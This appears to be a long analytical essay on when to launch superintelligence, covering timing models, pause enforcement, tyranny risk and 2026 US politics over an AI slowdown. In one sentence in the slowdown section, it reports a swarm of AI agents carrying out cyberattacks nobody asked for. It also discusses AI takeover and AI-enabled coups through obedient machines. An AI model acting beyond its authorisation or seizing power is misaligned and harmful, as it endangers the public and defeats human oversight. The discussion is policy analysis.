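A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs the same two dangers for humanity as a whole. Binder wants to maximise the chance that humanity survives, so the danger of waiting is λ, the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AI. AI should be launched once the launch risk has fallen to λ/(λ + *r*). This is Bostrom's expression with the risk of extinction in place of an individual's risk of death, and with no risk after a successful launch.

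Humanity is much less likely to go extinct in any given year than an individual is to die, so the best wait is much longer. In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. On those numbers, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 per cent, which would take nearly 40 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

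Binder's model also shows how better safety research could backfire. A government that feared a nuclear attack might estimate its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent and be willing to launch an AI system at a risk of about 9 per cent. If a new safety technique cut the risk of launching from 12 per cent to 8, that government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, roughly estimates how much existential risk a delay would remove and how much it would add. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and other such dangers together add an estimated risk of only about 0.003 per cent a year.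 A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If these were the only dangers of waiting, humanity could wait a thousand years.

Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8 per cent this century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. A safe superintelligence might protect people from these dangers, so McAleese opposes waiting for centuries and suggests slowing down other dangerous technologies as well. Spread evenly over the century, 8 per cent is about 0.08 per cent a year. McAleese guesses that a year of AI safety research would remove one percentage point of risk, about twelve times as much as the delay would add. That guess could be badly wrong, but it would have to be about twelve times too high for the delay to add more risk than it removed.

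The next table applies the different costs of waiting to the same rate of safety progress, 20 per cent a year.

| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 9.8% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| Individual deaths, at the real rate | 0.76% | 3.0% | 2.3 years | 8.5 years | 12.7 years |
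| Extinction, in Binder's example | 0.1% | 0.45% | 11 years | 17 years | 21 years |
| Extinction from asteroids, war and similar dangers, in McAleese's estimate | 0.003% | 0.013% | 27 years | 33 years | 37 years |

The loss from waiting is about 800 times smaller in the last row than in the first, but the optimal delay is only about 30 years longer. With steady progress, the launch soon becomes so safe that further waiting is pointless. Delays of centuries make sense only if progress is very slow or nearly stops while the risk is still high.

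In a newer model, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world remains vulnerable, from transition risk, which comes from taking a dangerous step. They argue that slowing down is a mistake if the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If the world has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, taking 50 years carries a total risk of about 5 per cent, and taking 25 years about 2.5 per cent. This is a good argument for moving quickly through an era of dangerous biotechnology. But the risk from launching a superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, and hurrying would leave less time to reduce it.

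### When to stop instead of when to start

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when society should stop using AI, rather than how long it should delay it. In his basic model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year it runs. Society can enjoy the growth for a while and then switch the AI off. The only choice is when to stop, because waiting doesn't make the AI any safer.

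The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would grow about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If extra income loses its value faster, which is another standard assumption, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. It should stop sooner because, as people get richer, they gain less from extra income and have more to lose by dying.

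An extra year of healthy life doesn't lose its value the way extra wealth does. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, the total risk that the society in Jones's model should accept rises greatly if AI can reduce death rates. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Accelerationists who predict enormous economic growth but cannot say which diseases AI would cure are relying on the weaker part of that case.

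In all these models, someone can choose the launch date. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race between the United States and China as a game in which each side may try to launch first. Investment theory usually recommends waiting before making an uncertain and irreversible choice, but both countries are speeding up while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe. A government that waits three years for safety gains little if its rival launches after one, so without an agreement, neither side can simply follow a formula for the best date.

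### The people Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom's choice to count only living people drew the most criticism. One critic on LessWrong argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom answered that he was exploring one moral view among several, and wrote, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out to keep the paper from getting too long.

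He also argued that real governments care much more about today's citizens than about people in future millennia, and often leave later generations with large debts. The critic agreed that people care less about the future, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive is happy.

Another reader tested how much this matters by running Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. When the risk of extinction started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the recommended delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6. Launching a few years late reduces each person's life expectancy very little in this model, so even a mild concern for the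 future justifies a much longer delay.

Evidence about what people want is mixed. Häggström suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, but nobody in the exchange cited a poll on the question. A commenter who defended Bostrom cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that most people don't spontaneously regard human extinction as uniquely bad, though more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences.

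Bostrom considers people's concern for each other but thinks its effects roughly cancel out. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Häggström objects that the analysis still counts only people alive today.

### Who agrees to the surgery?

Häggström's complaint about consent is harder to answer by adjusting the model. A reader on LessWrong raised a similar objection, that Bostrom treats the timing of the surgery as a planner's decision and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision, but someone can still analyse the options to inform it. He also expects that the people who decide about AI will lack full legitimacy, so it is useful to know which direction to push them in.

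That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails. One patient's decision to have an operation doesn't force anyone else to have it, whereas a single company's decision about superintelligence could expose everyone to the risk.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a bold claim while leaving himself an easy retreat. Bostrom says in the conclusion that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also says outright that surgery is the right analogy for superintelligence, without adding that this holds only on one moral view. Häggström fears that powerful people, including the heads of AI companies, will remember the slogan without its conditions. Bostrom conceded on the forum that his work might be misused this way, and said staying "on message" is not one of his strengths.

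### Does it matter whether people live for 1,400 years?

Critics also attacked the figure of 1,400 years. One reader said that Bostrom could as easily have chosen a million or a billion years, which would have made immediate launch look right in nearly every case. Bostrom admitted picking the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but said that longer lives would not have that effect in his fuller models.

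He is right, and the simple timing formula shows why. With risk falling by 20 per cent a year, raising life expectancy from 1,400 years to a billion moves the launch risk only from 9.8 per cent to 10.1, because a longer life raises both the value of a successful launch and the loss from a failed one. But if people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent would grow from about 7 years to 12. So critics would do better to question whether superintelligence would defeat ageing at all than to dispute how many centuries people would gain.

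### Is a tolerable risk acceptable?

The clearest objection to Bostrom's 97 per cent figure came from a reader who imagined a different bargain. Instead of taking a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies, the world kills 97 per cent of people for certain and gives the other 3 per cent lives of 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is the same in both cases, yet almost everyone would find the reader's bargain monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should find Bostrom's gamble worse still, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

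Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and he built the later models because life expectancy leaves out so much. He added that choosing people to kill may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that the lottery would produce very unequal lives.

Both replies are reasonable, but the later models share part of the problem. Their optimal policy is often to launch with a risk of 10 or 20 per cent, because the decision still depends only on the total expected years of life for people alive today. Engineers don't certify an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing, even if the average passenger would gain from the trip. They ask whether someone could make it safer first, and the passengers can refuse to board.

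## How does the risk of lasting tyranny change the calculation?

Bostrom's and Binder's timing models calculate the best date to launch superintelligence as if someone could set it directly, though Bostrom concedes near the end of his paper that nobody can. A delay has to be enforced. The models leave out the risk that a government strong enough to stop every company and laboratory from building superintelligence might save humanity from extinction and then use the same power to rule it forever.

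### Why totalitarian states have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan tried to estimate this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan writes that totalitarian governments, including those of Russia, Germany and China, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of their rulers.

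None of these regimes stayed fully totalitarian for long. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky. Hitler lost a war, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan thinks new leaders relax the system partly because they have seen how much better people live in freer countries. A regime could hide those countries from its future leaders, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

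North Korea shows that a regime can survive this dilemma. One family has ruled since 1948, through two successions, beside a free and much richer neighbour. It has isolated its people almost completely, which has left them very poor, as Caplan's theory predicts.

Technology could make tyranny easier to sustain. The 80,000 Hours profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by a careers advice charity, says Caplan worries about better surveillance, ways to engineer people's behaviour, and longer lives for dictators. Longer lives complicate Bostrom's case for haste. If superintelligence gave ordinary people another 1,400 years, it would presumably do the same for tyrants, whose deaths have been one of the main ways tyrannies soften.

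AI could also help a regime outlive its founder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rulers can never be sure their human supporters will stay loyal, but could be much surer of AI supporters. It adds that if such AI protected the constitution of a global government with no competing states, that constitution might last for an extremely long time.

Caplan fears world government more than any other political change because its officials would have no freer country to compare their own with and no rival to keep up with. The law professor Ilya Somin, who supports free trade and open migration, argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that voters already know too little about national politics and that a world government would make this problem worse.

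Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He acknowledged how much guesswork went into this figure, which he quotes on Econlib (2008). Spread evenly over the first thousand years, it comes to about 0.005 per cent a year. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, but it describes Caplan's estimate as one of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a stricter condition than lasting a thousand years.

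Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. Fascists and communists both claimed that only great sacrifices could save the world from grave danger. He concluded that "moderation and inaction are underrated", and pointed out that many countries that did nothing about poverty became rich through gradual growth.

A country can recover from a decade of neglecting poverty, but extinction is permanent. Caplan could set this difference aside because he didn't think extinction was likely. Of all the dangers in the book, including AI, only nuclear war made him hesitate. His advice therefore depends as much on his low estimate of the other risks as on the history of totalitarianism.

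### What makes a dystopia inescapable

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts both extinction and a dystopia that humanity cannot recover from as existential catastrophes. In passages that 80,000 Hours quotes, he distinguishes these dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. The most familiar kind is the enforced dystopia that Orwell described. Ord sees Hitler and Stalin as proof that a regime can keep extreme control over a huge population, though he doubts they had the means to make that control last. AI could now monitor everything that happens in public and online. Encrypted messages help dissidents, but Ord thinks there is a credible chance that rulers will gain more from technology than their opponents.

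To meet Ord's definition, a dystopia has to destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, but it doesn't have to last millions of years or be impossible to escape. For example, the regime might last until an asteroid killed everyone, or it might fall but leave people too weak to rebuild. If humanity could still flourish once the regime fell, Ord would call the period a dark age.

Which tyrannies matter in the calculation depends on which of the two moral views one takes. Suppose a world dictatorship lasts 500 years and then collapses, leaving humanity's prospects intact. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, the dictatorship takes up 0.00005 per cent of them, which is a negligible loss on the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view it is almost as bad as a permanent dictatorship, because most people alive today would spend the rest of their lives under it. Someone who cares mainly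 about future generations should therefore use a lower figure for the risk of tyranny than someone who cares only about people alive now.

### How enforcing a pause could backfire

The forum author dsj thinks that advocates of slowing AI overlook the risk of lasting tyranny. They often present a choice between a large risk of extinction and a short, harmless delay. But whoever controlled the world's compute would have enormous power, because compute matters so much and the rules would have to be severe. dsj thinks that severe controls would probably create significantly more risk than they removed, especially now that many democracies are weakening. dsj gives no numbers to support this judgement, which covers only severe controls.

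Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is dsj's fear that the system for enforcing a pause would push the world towards totalitarianism. Another is that governments would exempt national security from the pause. AI development would then move from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it, and a coup would become easier. Safety research might also get worse. The If Anyone Builds It treaty already includes a partial exemption of this kind, since it monitors military data centres less closely.

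A pause could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, officials could decide that it was too soon. This could happen even if everyone were perfectly rational, because people in power are rarely very old or very sick, and each new group of leaders might have good reasons of its own to wait a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but it might not if a single international body controlled the timing.

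Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their treaty's restrictions once researchers have spent years solving safety problems and agree on methods that work. They think five years might not be enough, and point out that leaders could end a long halt early. Ending it early may be hard, though, because an official who did so would get the blame for any disaster, while one who extended the halt would rarely get blamed for cures that never arrived.

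Another suggested condition for ending the halt is a single AI project under global monitoring. It might be the safest way to build superintelligence, but whoever ran it would come close to having the world authority that Caplan fears. Ending the halt this way could therefore threaten liberty as much as the halt itself.

### Longer pauses need more power

Bostrom compares pauses by a leading company, by one government and by international treaty. A company with a lead over its rivals could use that time for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive for these reasons, but the leading companies are currently only months apart.

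A company's pause carries a political risk, because a few executives would have the most powerful AI in the world to themselves while the pause lasted. Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and then pause just before launch would make this period longer.

A government could impose a longer moratorium, but this would carry more risk of bureaucracy, military control and a "self-coup", in which a leader already in office seizes total power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement that makes superintelligence taboo than if officials adopt it as a practical measure. The moratorium's length would still depend on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

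A treaty that banned all new frontier systems, including military ones, could reduce the risk of a self-coup or an arms race. But it would be the most likely of the three to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. Bostrom also sees some risk that the body enforcing it would eventually become a global totalitarian system. With looser enforcement, the least cooperative states would continue development in secret or refuse to join. Scher and colleagues think that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

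The length of the delay therefore largely determines how much power somebody must hold. The short pauses that Bostrom often recommends might need only a limited deal. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest AI data centres were idle. A halt lasting decades would need the whole global system, so people who favour such a long halt must accept much more political risk.

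### Tyranny without a pause

An unregulated race could also end in tyranny, so none of this settles whether a pause makes tyranny more likely overall. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize a country. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking could replace these soldiers and civil servants. According to the report, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are vulnerable too.

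In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson described how a president might use military AI to seize power. In his scenario, the United States rushes AI into its armed forces during a crisis with China. The president insists that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and that drones have never checked whether an order is legal. Critics warn that this would allow a coup, but the president has enough support to ignore them. Later, the drones clear protesters from the streets, and the president starts to disregard courts and Congress. This scenario requires machines that are loyal to the president, but it does not require a brilliant strategy.

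Companies have rarely been able to stage coups. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over a country. A manufacturer that tried would need soldiers, whom the armed forces train to respect the law, and would have to persuade rival manufacturers to join in. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if only one to three companies had the best AI, each would have few or no rivals to persuade.

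Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger from AI, after AI systems taking over. He ranks them above terrorism with AI-designed diseases because very few people want to kill everybody, while many want more power, including some who will control advanced AI. The description of another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives the chance of such coups as about 10 per cent over 30 years. Such estimates are rare, and this one doesn't give the chance of a lasting world tyranny, which is far less likely than a coup in one country.

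Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview published by Qureshi, she worries that a small group with huge, fast AI workforces could bypass checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, adds that governments and employers listen to people partly because they need people's work. If AI did that work, people would lose this leverage even if several AI companies were still competing.

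Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call power concentration extreme when most people lose power in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They describe the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning shot. They also report that Nvidia made 83 per cent by value of the AI chips sold in early 2026, and that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The dispute and this market concentration both arose without a pause or a licensing regime.

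People who study catastrophic risks now take this problem more seriously than they used to. In its profile on totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours said it knew of nobody who worked on the problem full-time. It now ranks extreme power concentration as its second most pressing problem, according to Forethought, the research group where Davidson and Hadshar work. The LessWrong post includes a guess that about a dozen people study it full-time.

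Freedom might also become harder to defend as technology improves. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) shares the worry behind Bostrom's black balls, that one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply. He is a libertarian, but he finds this argument against liberty hard to answer. He doubts that governments could identify every dangerous technology in time, or that defences would keep up. The only other option he can think of is constant surveillance of everyone, especially government officials, and he asks readers for a better one.

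A reader replied that states have been the most effective tool for destroying whole peoples, so a stronger state is itself an existential risk. Huemer agreed, but said this doesn't solve the problem of murderous individuals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that nobody can prevent extinction unless the power to prevent it exists somewhere, whether in one place or many.

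Scher and colleagues respond to critics who call their treaty authoritarian by pointing to the danger of an unregulated race. The coups report only partly supports this argument. A cap on training would stop a chief executive from gaining sole control of a superintelligence, but it would do much less to stop a president, who might end up controlling the chips. Whether controls on AI raise or lower the risk of tyranny depends largely on whether companies or governments are more likely to seize power.

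Successful safety research could also make a coup easier. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, observed that a president with a robot army needs AI that reliably does what it is told, which is what many safety researchers are trying to build. Davidson answered that a president who wrongly believed the robots were obedient would go ahead with a coup anyway and later lose power to them. But he accepted that if everyone knew AI could not yet be made reliably obedient, solving that problem would make a coup more likely. A well-run pause could therefore reduce the risk of extinction but raise the risk of tyranny, even if no regulators abused their power.

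### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple inequality can show how these risks trade off. Let a good future have a value of 1, extinction 0, and life under a lasting tyranny *u*. Tyranny is as bad as extinction if *u* is 0, and worse if *u* is negative. Let *p* be the chance of extinction and *q* the chance of lasting tyranny, with subscript 0 for a world without controls on AI and subscript 1 for a world with them. The chance of a good future is then 1 − *p* − *q*.

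The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p* − *q*) + *qu*, which equals 1 − *p* − *q*(1 − *u*). Controls also cause a loss from delay, *d*. They are worth having if the value with controls, minus *d*, is higher than the value without them, which works out as:

p₀ − p₁ > (q₁ − q₀)(1 − u) + d

The left side is the fall in extinction risk. The right side is the rise in tyranny risk, multiplied by how much worse tyranny is than a good future, plus the loss from delay.

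Suppose that controls cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, raise the risk of tyranny from 3 per cent to 6 per cent, and cause a loss from delay of 1 per cent. These numbers are invented for illustration. The left side of the inequality is 6 points. If tyranny is as bad as extinction (*u* = 0), the right side is 3 × 1 + 1 = 4, so the controls are worth having. If *u* is −1, the right side is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, and they aren't. The controls stop being worth having when *u* falls below about −0.67.

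The table keeps the fall in extinction risk at 6 points and varies the other inputs.

| Risk of tyranny | Loss from delay | Right side if u = 0 | Right side if u = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3% to 6% | 1% | 4 points: worth it | 7 points: not worth it |
| Rises from 3% to 6% | 2.3% | 5.3 points: worth it | 8.3 points: not worth it |
| Rises from 3% to 6% | 7% | 10 points: not worth it | 13 points: not worth it |
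| Falls from 3% to 1% | 1% | −1 point: worth it | −3 points: worth it |
| Falls from 3% to 1% | 7% | 5 points: worth it | 3 points: worth it |

The loss of 7 per cent is roughly the share of people who would die during a three-year wait at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, if superintelligence would otherwise have saved them all. With a loss that large, the controls aren't worth imposing even if they don't affect the risk of tyranny, because 7 is more than 6. Someone who accepts that figure can reject the controls without being a libertarian. At the real death rate of about 0.76 per cent a year, the loss is 2.3 per cent, and whether the controls are worth imposing again depends on how bad tyranny would be.

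On the impersonal view, a three-year delay does almost no harm, so a loss of 1 per cent must come from something else, such as the chance that the pause never ends. If that chance were 1 per cent, and humanity lost nearly all its potential without superintelligence, *d* would be about 1 per cent. If it were 3 per cent, the controls would no longer be worth having even if tyranny were only as bad as extinction. The danger of a permanent pause can therefore matter as much as the danger of a police state, even though such a pause involves no oppression.

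The last two rows show what happens if controls make tyranny less likely, as Scher and colleagues expect. The first term on the right becomes negative, so the lower risk of tyranny helps to offset the harm from delay. The effect of *u* also reverses. People who think tyranny is worse than death have more reason to oppose controls that raise the risk of tyranny, and more reason to support controls that lower it. Two people who think tyranny is equally bad could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a treaty because one fears tyranny by presidents and the other fears tyranny by chief executives.

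Nobody knows what value to give *u*. dsj and 80,000 Hours both allow that lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction, which would make *u* negative. Caplan's history gives some reason to hope for better, since the regimes he describes used most of their terror to remake people rather than to stay in power. A ruler with loyal machines might have no interest in remaking anyone, and life under that ruler might still be worth living. But the ruler also wouldn't need people's work, and so would have little practical reason to look after them.

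The inequality is most sensitive to *p*, the risk of extinction without controls, when people disagree about it as widely as Caplan and Yudkowsky do. If the risk is only 0.5 per cent, removing all of it can't make up for a 1 per cent loss from delay, however trustworthy the government is. If the risk is 95 per cent and controls would cut it to 25, they would be worth having even if they raised the risk of tyranny from 1 per cent to 31 and tyranny were as much worse than extinction as a good future is better than it. The gain would be 70 points and the loss 61, made up of twice the 30-point rise in the risk of tyranny plus 1 point for delay.

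## How have politicians, companies and the public argued the tradeoff?

American politicians rarely weigh the risk from AI, the risk from the state and the cost of delay against each other. In 2025 and 2026 they mostly treated state power and delay as a single objection to regulation, or mentioned neither and argued that slowing down would let China win.

### What Sacks meant by "Orwellian AI"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That autumn he said on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, that "woke AI" was too weak a term for models that distort their answers to suit the people in power. He preferred "Orwellian AI", and thought such AI was a greater danger than anything in the *Terminator* films.

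Sacks was therefore talking about biased models, not safety tests or registers of chips, but he did blame regulation for the bias. He criticised Biden's executive order and Colorado's AI law, which makes developers guard against discrimination by their systems. He expected companies to comply by building liberal politics into their models. This is control of information, one of the three things that Orwell combined. It is a reasonable fear when a government makes rules about what models may say, but it has little to do with a rule about how many chips are in a building.

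The same fear applies to the administration that Sacks advised. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral. By October, 404 Media had reported that Anthropic promised the administration its AI wasn't woke, and Amodei had published a statement defending the company's record on bias. The order is much weaker than a censorship law because it covers only what the government buys, but it gives companies that want government contracts a reason to please the officials who judge their models' answers.

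Most of Sacks's other complaints are about speed and competition. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for state rules that hurt start-ups. By August 2026 he was saying that Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The comparison touches on state power, since a DMV can turn people away, but it is mainly a complaint about delay because few people see the DMV as a threat to liberty. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to assume all regulation slows technology and leads to capture, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power (Fortune, 2026). He thought both views were too simple because so much depends on the particular rule.

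The New York Times reported in late 2025 that Sacks or his firm still held stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. He denied that this gave him a conflict of interest.

### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). His post soon had more than 115 million views. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money by leaving.

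On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

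Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to pause late, although Amodei wanted companies to keep training models while outside evaluators confirmed that the safeguards were keeping up.

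Amodei also described the harm of delay in more personal terms than his opponents did. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, also agreed.

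Trump refused the next day. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, also reported the reactions of two House leaders, neither of whom gave details. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted some safety measures but no loss of the American lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development.

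In these reported remarks, Trump and Johnson said they were worried about losing to China. Neither objected that a slowdown would need surveillance or that it would lead to deaths. Libertarians and accelerationists have developed both objections at length, but these were largely missing from the most prominent political argument about AI that year.

Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, first replied by telling the heads of the AI companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could "agree not to build it". In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, Bolt (2026) took this to mean that the companies didn't need Washington's permission. A few days later, Sacks portrayed the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political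 ploy for major players*.

The alarm predated both the resignation and Amodei's essay, though the timing does look convenient, since the essay followed the resignation within days and an election was approaching. Stanciuc (2026) recalled in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the government to create the means to pace development. Nearly half of them worked at Anthropic, but about 600 did not, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Coxon's lost shares also count against a financial motive, though not against a political one.

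### Can companies agree to slow down?

Sacks's first reply deserves more consideration than his second, because if companies can restrain themselves, the government needs no new powers and most of the libertarian objections disappear. A company can slow down alone, and Anthropic invited evaluators in without asking anybody. But a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to faster rivals, so Amodei wanted the companies to act together.

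American antitrust law, which dates from the Sherman Act of 1890, restricts agreements between competitors to limit production. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that this law might prevent a joint pause. Amodei asked for a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The suit doesn't prove that a pact exists or that it would be illegal, but it does show that without the government's approval, it is risky for competitors to agree not to build something.

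The suit is also an unusual version of the argument about delay, because accelerationists usually object to governments slowing AI down. A pact between companies could hurt the same customers and patients without government involvement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared some of Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but drew the opposite conclusion, that the government should enforce the rules. Karpf believed that Amodei was sincere, but wrote that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thought that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf thought that evaluators whom a company invites in,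 and whose staff may hope for a far better-paid job there, were more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

Some evidence supports this scepticism. Three days before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it is also what a market leader would want.

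On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these measures would by itself slow the companies down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the message to the companies was to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". So Sacks's view mostly prevailed, at least for now. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but a week later Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, found that the White House had little interest in regulation.

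In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace frontier AI generally. He still considered an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

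In September, civil liberties concerns were mainly about secrecy. The Trump administration had written a security framework for AI and declined to publish it. Organisations from both the left and the right objected to the lack of accountability and asked to see it. Published rules would meet much of that objection, though a libertarian who fears state power in general would want fewer rules.

### If only democracies slow down

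The argument about China combines the objections about state power and delay. If democracies slow down and China doesn't, the delay could strengthen an authoritarian state, even if every official in Washington behaved perfectly.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the case at length. AI could replace the people a ruler depends on, as in the coups that Davidson and his co-authors fear, but here the ruler would be a government that already holds power by force. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and adds that China has exported such technology to other autocrats.

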